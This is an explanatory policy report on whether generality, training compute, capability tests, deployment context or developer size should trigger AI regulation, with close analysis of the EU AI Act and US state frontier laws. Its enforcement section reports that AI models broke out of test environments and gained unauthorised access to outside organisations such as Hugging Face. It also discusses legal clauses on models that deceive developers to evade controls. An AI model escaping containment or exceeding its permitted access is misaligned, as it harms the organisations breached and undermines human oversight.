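# Is generality a useful variable for regulating and evaluating AI risk?

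## What a regulator can attach duties to

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from spam filters to the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of the most advanced systems may have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack autonomously. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and several American states have adopted rules that place extra duties on developers of such systems. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it against theft or report serious incidents. The large AI companies have written similar policies for themselves.

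Every rule that imposes these duties must specify which AI it covers, since nobody wants to impose them on the maker of a spam filter. One possible criterion is generality, meaning the breadth of distinct tasks a model can do competently, as opposed to how well it does any one of them. The EU has based a legal category on it. Other rules use the amount of training computation, test results, how the system is used or the size of the company, and many combine several of these.

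### Triggers and findings

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a model, system or company under a duty. Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in older fields of law. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Without a threshold, a regulator must either impose the duties on everyone or examine every product to decide which ones need more scrutiny.

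Regulators cannot measure danger directly, so they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for it. A bank's assets, for example, are a proxy for the damage its collapse would do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) severely criticize the proxies that trigger duties under AI laws, but they grant that relying on a proxy is not a flaw in itself.

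Crossing a threshold triggers scrutiny but does not establish that a system is dangerous. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe the threshold as an initial filter, after which the developer runs capability evaluations (tests of what the model can do) to determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and proceed to a thorough study of the site only if it does.

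EU law similarly distinguishes the trigger from the finding. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model crosses the EU's upper threshold may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones and should not be in the upper tier. The company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Heim and Koessler conclude from this distinction that a crude trigger should carry cheap and reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator, and that costly safeguards should wait for better evidence.

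### Models and systems, general and narrow

A regulator also has to decide what the trigger applies to. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found that many of them muddle the terms "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the way those numbers fit together). A system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* makes much the same distinction. For example, GPT-3.5 was a model, and the original ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI built around it.

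The distinction between a model and the application built on it has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues recount the Chinese case of AlienChat, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not remove any personal data that may still have been embedded in the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, so a regulatory trigger based on measuring the model alone will miss them.

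A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. Its opposite in EU law is the general-purpose AI model, which shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. A narrow system can still be very capable, like a chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else. It can also take a lot of computation to train. The Commission's examples of models outside the general-purpose category include a speech transcriber and a weather model, each trained with ten times the computation that normally suggests generality.

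### The five triggers

Generality triggers the EU's basic tier of duties on models. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must, among other things, document it for companies that build products on it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its upper tier, for models "with systemic risk", when that total exceeds 10²⁵.

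Tested capability means what the model does in evaluations, especially evaluations of dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives as examples the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each require stronger security and tighter release controls when a model reaches set capability thresholds.

Deployment context means who uses a system, where, and for what purpose. The EU lists "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and education, and imposes duties on the systems used for them, regardless of the size of the underlying model. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for most of those duties. A related variable is reach, the number of people and businesses that use a model.

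A regulator can base duties on a developer's size, which is a feature of the company rather than its technology. California's frontier AI law singles out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. That test applies only to companies that have also crossed a compute threshold, and size and compute tests are often paired this way. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, would cover a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

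### How to count training compute

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of operations is different from a chip's speed, which engineers quote in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate a single chip would need some 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

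For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Passing a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training procedure then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

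The Commission works through an example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Another of its examples has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the larger model's, because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows a 30 percent margin of error.

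These two examples fall on opposite sides of 10²³ FLOP, the compute threshold in the Commission's working test for generality. A model that exceeds it, and can generate language or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission saw no feasible way to list the tasks that a general model must perform, so it uses compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions in both directions. So even where legal duties depend on generality, a company usually calculates compute first.

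### What makes a good trigger

The most important test of a trigger for duties is whether it tracks danger. Compute does so indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, say that none of these links is tight and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities track danger much more directly.

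A company can estimate compute before training begins, but it can test a model only once it exists and count users only after release. The California report points out that a duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns after deployment that the duty applied.

It also matters who can check the measurement. The same report describes an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether they were covered, which resulted in "widespread null compliance". Cloud providers could in principle confirm how much compute a customer used, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Outsiders can rerun an evaluation if they have access to the model.

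A trigger should also exclude small firms that pose little risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, so most start-ups and universities fall below these thresholds for now. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller developers. Exempting small companies outright would require a generic measure of company size, which the California report advises against. The Chinese firm DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and a headcount rule could miss leading AI developers while covering big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out.

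Triggers also differ in how easily developers can game them. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game, because cutting it (with the same methods) also cuts the model's ability, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score and keep the ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more doubtful. They question what counts as training, such as whether to include the computation that produces artificial training data, and they expect companies to exploit the answers to stay just under the threshold. Precise counting rules help. The Commission's guidelines, for example, count the computation used to produce artificial data that a developer keeps private, including discarded samples. However, every compute threshold in force covers only training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) observes, and a model can also gain ability from extra computation while it is answering.

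No trigger passes all of these tests, and the triggers that are easy to measure tend to track danger only loosely. Generality is hard to measure, and how well it tracks danger is disputed.

### Two kinds of mistake

A trigger can cover a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). The table compares two triggers on five invented models. One trigger covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other covers any model with broad abilities.

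| Invented model | Breadth | Training compute | Dangerous capability? | Compute rule | Generality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chat assistant | Broad | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Weather forecaster | Narrow | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | False positive | Correct |
| Homework helper | Broad | 5 × 10²³ | No | Correct | False positive |
| Compact reasoning model | Broad | 8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | False negative | Correct |
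| Virus-design model | Narrow | 1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | False negative | False negative |

Combining the rules changes the errors but does not remove them. If either trigger is enough, the regulator covers four models, two of them needlessly, and still misses the virus-design model. If the law requires both triggers, it covers only the chat assistant.

The table is invented, so it can't show how often each row occurs in reality, but the misses are plausible. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month. On the last row, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

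A false positive costs the developer money and takes up the time of the regulator's few technical experts, while a false negative may mean that nobody examines the system. A regulator can tolerate many false positives if the duty is only to send a notification, but not if it is to halt a release.

### What generality would have to add

The question is whether generality helps a regulator predict danger better than the other variables do alone. Suppose a broad model and a narrow one have the same training compute, the same results on tests for dangerous capabilities, the same uses, and developers of the same size. If the broad model in such pairs more often turns out to be dangerous, generality adds information. If not, it adds nothing to what the regulator already knows, and at present it is no easier to measure than the other variables.

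The comparison is hard to make because tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and breadth might matter most for the others.

There is also a case for regulating general-purpose models that would hold even if generality were useless as a sign of danger. The Commission justifies the basic documentation duties because many other companies build on these models and need to understand them.

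## How the EU AI Act defines generality and systemic risk

The EU AI Act is the only major law that makes generality itself a trigger for legal duties, although the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 attached duties mainly to a system's intended purpose. Under that proposal, software sold for screening job applicants would be high-risk whatever technology it used. Large language models fitted this scheme badly because a model that can draft letters, write software and screen job applicants has no single intended purpose, and its developer may not know how customers will use it.

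Legislators therefore added a second track. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out, the governments of the member states added provisions on "general purpose AI systems" to their version of the bill. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", which it defined partly by the generality of their output. France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave such models to codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 kept the rules based on use and added two tiers of duties for the models themselves, one for all general-purpose models and a higher one for the most advanced. Both tracks can apply at once, so a company that builds a hiring tool on its own language model has duties for both the tool and the model.

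### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model includes models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. Because the words "including where" introduce this phrase, a model trained in some other way could still qualify.

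The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model centres on whether the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Recital 97 bases the definition on "key functional characteristics", so the test is what the model can do. But the Act does not define significant generality. It sets no minimum number of tasks and gives no rule for deciding whether translating French and translating German are two tasks or one.

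In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats generality and the ability to perform many distinct tasks competently as separate conditions, so a model that fails either one is not general-purpose. The Commission never explains how a model could meet the second condition but not the first. All its examples of excluded models are excluded because they do too few things well. One example hints at what "competently" means. The ability to produce speech does not make a sound-effects generator general if the speech becomes incoherent within a brief conversation.

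The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether as a download, through an online interface or inside a chatbot. Others must also be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the Act as a whole. Breadth alone therefore never triggers a duty, because someone must also put the model on the EU market.

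Two more recitals, which explain the Act's articles but are not binding by themselves, address generality. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, a model's parameter count can also help determine its generality. Models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered" general. That was already a low threshold when legislators chose it, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can produce text, images or other content for many different tasks.

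### From a phrase to a number

The Commission's working test, 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or video, is largely based on Recital 98. According to the Commission, developers use roughly 10²³ FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. It chose compute because it combines model size and data in one number. It added the output condition because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives as wide a range of abilities. Image and video generators are usually narrower, but the Commission considers that their visual range can be wide enough to qualify.

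The draft had a threshold of 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. The threshold therefore partly reflects which developers the Commission wanted to regulate, not only where it thought generality begins. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that meeting the test created a presumption the provider could rebut in the draft, but is only an "indicative criterion" in the final version. This is weaker, because a presumption would normally leave the provider to prove the opposite.

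Three of the Commission's own examples show how the test works. The first is a language model with a billion parameters, whose training took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumes that the chips achieved half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The model's training compute exceeds the threshold and it generates text, so it counts as general-purpose unless it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

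The second is the 3.8-billion-parameter language model that came to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It falls just below the compute line, which suggests that it is not general-purpose. Yet it has almost four times the minimum parameter count in Recital 98, and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. The 600-million-parameter model is too small for the recital but above the compute line. Two official proxies for generality therefore give conflicting results for both models. The guidelines allow a model below the line to count as general "exceptionally", if it is in fact broad enough.

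The third is the speech transcriber, which generates text and is well above the compute threshold. It passes both parts of the test but is still not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe. The weather model fails the test itself because it produces neither language nor pictures. The Commission also excludes models that only sharpen images, play chess or set lyrics to music, even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

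Some models will be very close to the compute threshold. The Commission's example of an image generator comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the gap between that figure and the threshold is smaller than the 30 percent error the Commission allows in such estimates.

Compute has replaced generality as the test for most models, but exceptional cases still depend on a judgement about generality, for which the law provides no definition or measure. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks to make this judgement in future.

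### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For the 3.8-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is enough to train on about 1.1 trillion tokens, a third of the original data. A company that retrains all the parameters therefore reaches the threshold when it uses a third as much data as the original training did, regardless of the model's size. The Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid penalising work on small models. If the company cannot find out or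 estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the upper tier. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, except that if the original model is in the upper tier, it takes on the upper-tier duties too.

The rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, through any later training by the same company, to its use by customers.

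The weakness of the one-third rule is that it measures the compute used to modify a model rather than the resulting change in risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. A short round of extra training can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the company that does it would usually not become a provider. The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a lot to expect of a developer that has published its model for anyone to download.

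### The upper tier

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

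The standard for high-impact capabilities is relative to the best current models, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. Suppose that today's best model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. A model released three years from now could give the same help but might be so far behind the leaders that it lacked high-impact capabilities. Excluding it from that category would make sense only if society's defences had improved in the meantime.

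In principle, the Commission identifies high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, but it had not adopted any act specifying those tools when it issued the guidelines. The main automatic route into the systemic-risk tier was therefore Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether 10²⁵ is a good threshold is an empirical question about how compute relates to ability.

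A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider that contests the classification under Article 52 does so with the notification, for example by including actual or forecast benchmark results. It has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Classification depends on what the model can do without safeguards. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the risks remain and the provider still has to manage them.

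The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include parameters, data, compute, types of input and output, and the number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion is performance in evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training and how well it learns new ones. The Act therefore treats breadth as a sign of systemic risk as well as a condition for counting as a general-purpose model. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

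Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so a narrow system cannot be placed in the systemic-risk tier, however dangerous it is.

The table lists the main duties from the European Commission's FAQ. The open-source column applies only to developers who publish the model's parameters, let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and make no money from access to it.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
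|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
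| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

Only the last five duties are about danger, and in practice compute is what usually triggers them.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* concludes that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the developer's group.

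Article 51 also allows the Commission to change the compute threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. The text of the article on the legal reference site ai-act-law.eu gives the original figure of 10²⁵. The July 2025 guidelines also appear to be current, since DLA Piper's list of Commission guidance up to July 2026 contains nothing newer on the scope of the rules for general-purpose AI.

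### Enforcement and the question of unreleased models

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

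The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with upper-tier models received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. The Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

By then the AI Office already had a difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident with Google's Gemini. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI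 and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

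It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the research exclusion exempts testing, and the wording of Articles 2(8) and 3(63) supports their reading. The facts may support it too, since OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

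Andrš nevertheless argues that a company cannot assume a model is exempt because it stays in-house, and the Commission's guidelines offer some support for this. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might meet that description. For models that do reach the market, the Commission also holds that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers the model's whole life, from the main training run onward. The duty to notify can also arise before training is complete, which suggests that what happens before release matters.

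Recital 97 exempts models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, a narrower exemption than the article's. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's position therefore looks strongest for a test version of a model that the company later sold, and weakest for a model used only for experiments and never released. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

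This problem comes from the market condition, not from generality. A legislature could keep generality as the trigger and apply it from the start of training.

### Could a general model pass as a narrow one?

A provider cannot take a broad model outside the definition just by selling it as a narrow system, such as a legal assistant. The definition covers models regardless of how they reach the market, and the exception for large narrow models applies only if the model *can* do no more than a narrow set of tasks. A filter that blocks all but legal questions changes the system around the model, but the model itself remains just as general. The Commission also treats training on a broad range of text as an indication of generality, which makes it harder to describe a typical language model as narrow.

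It is less clear whether a model "displays" generality when the provider has trained the model itself to refuse every task outside the field of law, though it may still be capable of many others. The Commission treats capability and displaying generality as separate conditions, so the provider could argue that the model meets only the first. But the Commission also treats later specialisation by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, which counts against that argument. A rule that testers should judge ability with the refusals removed would settle the question, but the guidelines do not contain one.

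Compute can also understate what a model can do, most clearly in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission counts the computation that produces private training data but not the computation that trained the larger model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these, takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's official total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold for the upper tier, although part of its ability comes from a training run twenty times that size. The remedy is designation under Annex XIII, which does not depend on the threshold but does require someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel to notice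 the model first.

The same difficulty arises in the lower tier, where providers classify their own models. Only upper-tier models require a notification, so a company that decides its model is narrow does not have to tell anyone. Customer complaints and whistleblower reports may expose some mistakes. The Act has a better safeguard for systems in its listed high-risk areas. A provider who believes that such a system poses no significant risk must document that assessment before release and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration in 2026 but kept both duties. The Act has no equivalent safeguard for when a provider decides that a model above 10²³ FLOP is narrow.

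## American laws that combine compute with the developer's size

The first American rules for the most advanced AI used only training compute. Three states have since added a test of the developer's revenue. Their laws also mention breadth, but it matters much less than it does in the EU.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the order referred to breadth as well as compute.

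Companies also had to report large computing clusters. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the threshold as a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At full speed, a data centre with that capacity would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, but state legislators kept using its compute threshold. California's legislature had already used 10²⁶ in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that no finding in machine learning shows that models above this threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. To avoid covering smaller developers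 as chips got cheaper, the legislature added a second condition that the training compute had cost at least $100 million.

### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

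AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a collection of AI laws, contains four definitions that build on one another:

- A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.
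- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word.

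New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That version also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model, if the two had similar capabilities and the compute for the smaller one cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test and dropped the distillation clause. A distilled model that nearly matches a frontier model can therefore fall outside the definition in all three states. Restoring New York's clause would be the obvious remedy.

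The American phrase defines breadth by what the developer designed the model to do, while the EU definition goes by what the model can do. A company might argue that it designed a coding specialist that turned out to be good at much else, though a court would probably infer from the broad training data that the model was designed to be general. None of the statutes sets a minimum number of tasks. These details have probably mattered little so far, because companies that use 10²⁶ operations to train a language model nearly always want a broad one. But the breadth condition would exclude a weather model trained with that much compute, as well as a dangerous specialist model.

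Breadth matters more in California's whistleblower rules, which protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including those trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois protects only reports about frontier models, and New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

All three laws count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. They do not mention the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the European Commission includes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if the data generation counts, but 9.5 × 10²⁵ if it does not, which is just below the 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan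 raise the same problem about training runs that fail and restart from a saved copy. They warn that states could answer such questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

A company that modifies someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer in California or New York unless it uses enough compute itself to meet the state's threshold. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company modifying a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would become a provider if it used about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the modification.

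### What the laws require

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new frontier model it releases, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

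Only a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. Compute and revenue determine which companies have this duty, and those companies then evaluate their models' capabilities against thresholds they choose themselves. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

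The revenue test also determines who can be fined. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. None of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report or hides an incident.

California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it may operate a frontier model there. Only Illinois requires independent annual audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The audits and the framework duty both start in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's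 section on frameworks and transparency reports, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

These laws deal with unreleased models more clearly than the EU AI Act does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, and large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Incident reporting is narrower, because an event short of a catastrophe counts only if it involves death or injury, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably qualify only under the deception clause.

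### Reviews and federal replacements

Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. New York's regulator may recommend updates in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's from 2029.

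The think tank Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition that would change as models improve.

Congress may displace the state laws first. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so the developer's size would remain part of the trigger. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, and Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory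 organisation for the industry, which in the version described by Lawfare would bind all frontier developers. President Trump has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, but such an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than the states and base regulation on the company itself. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

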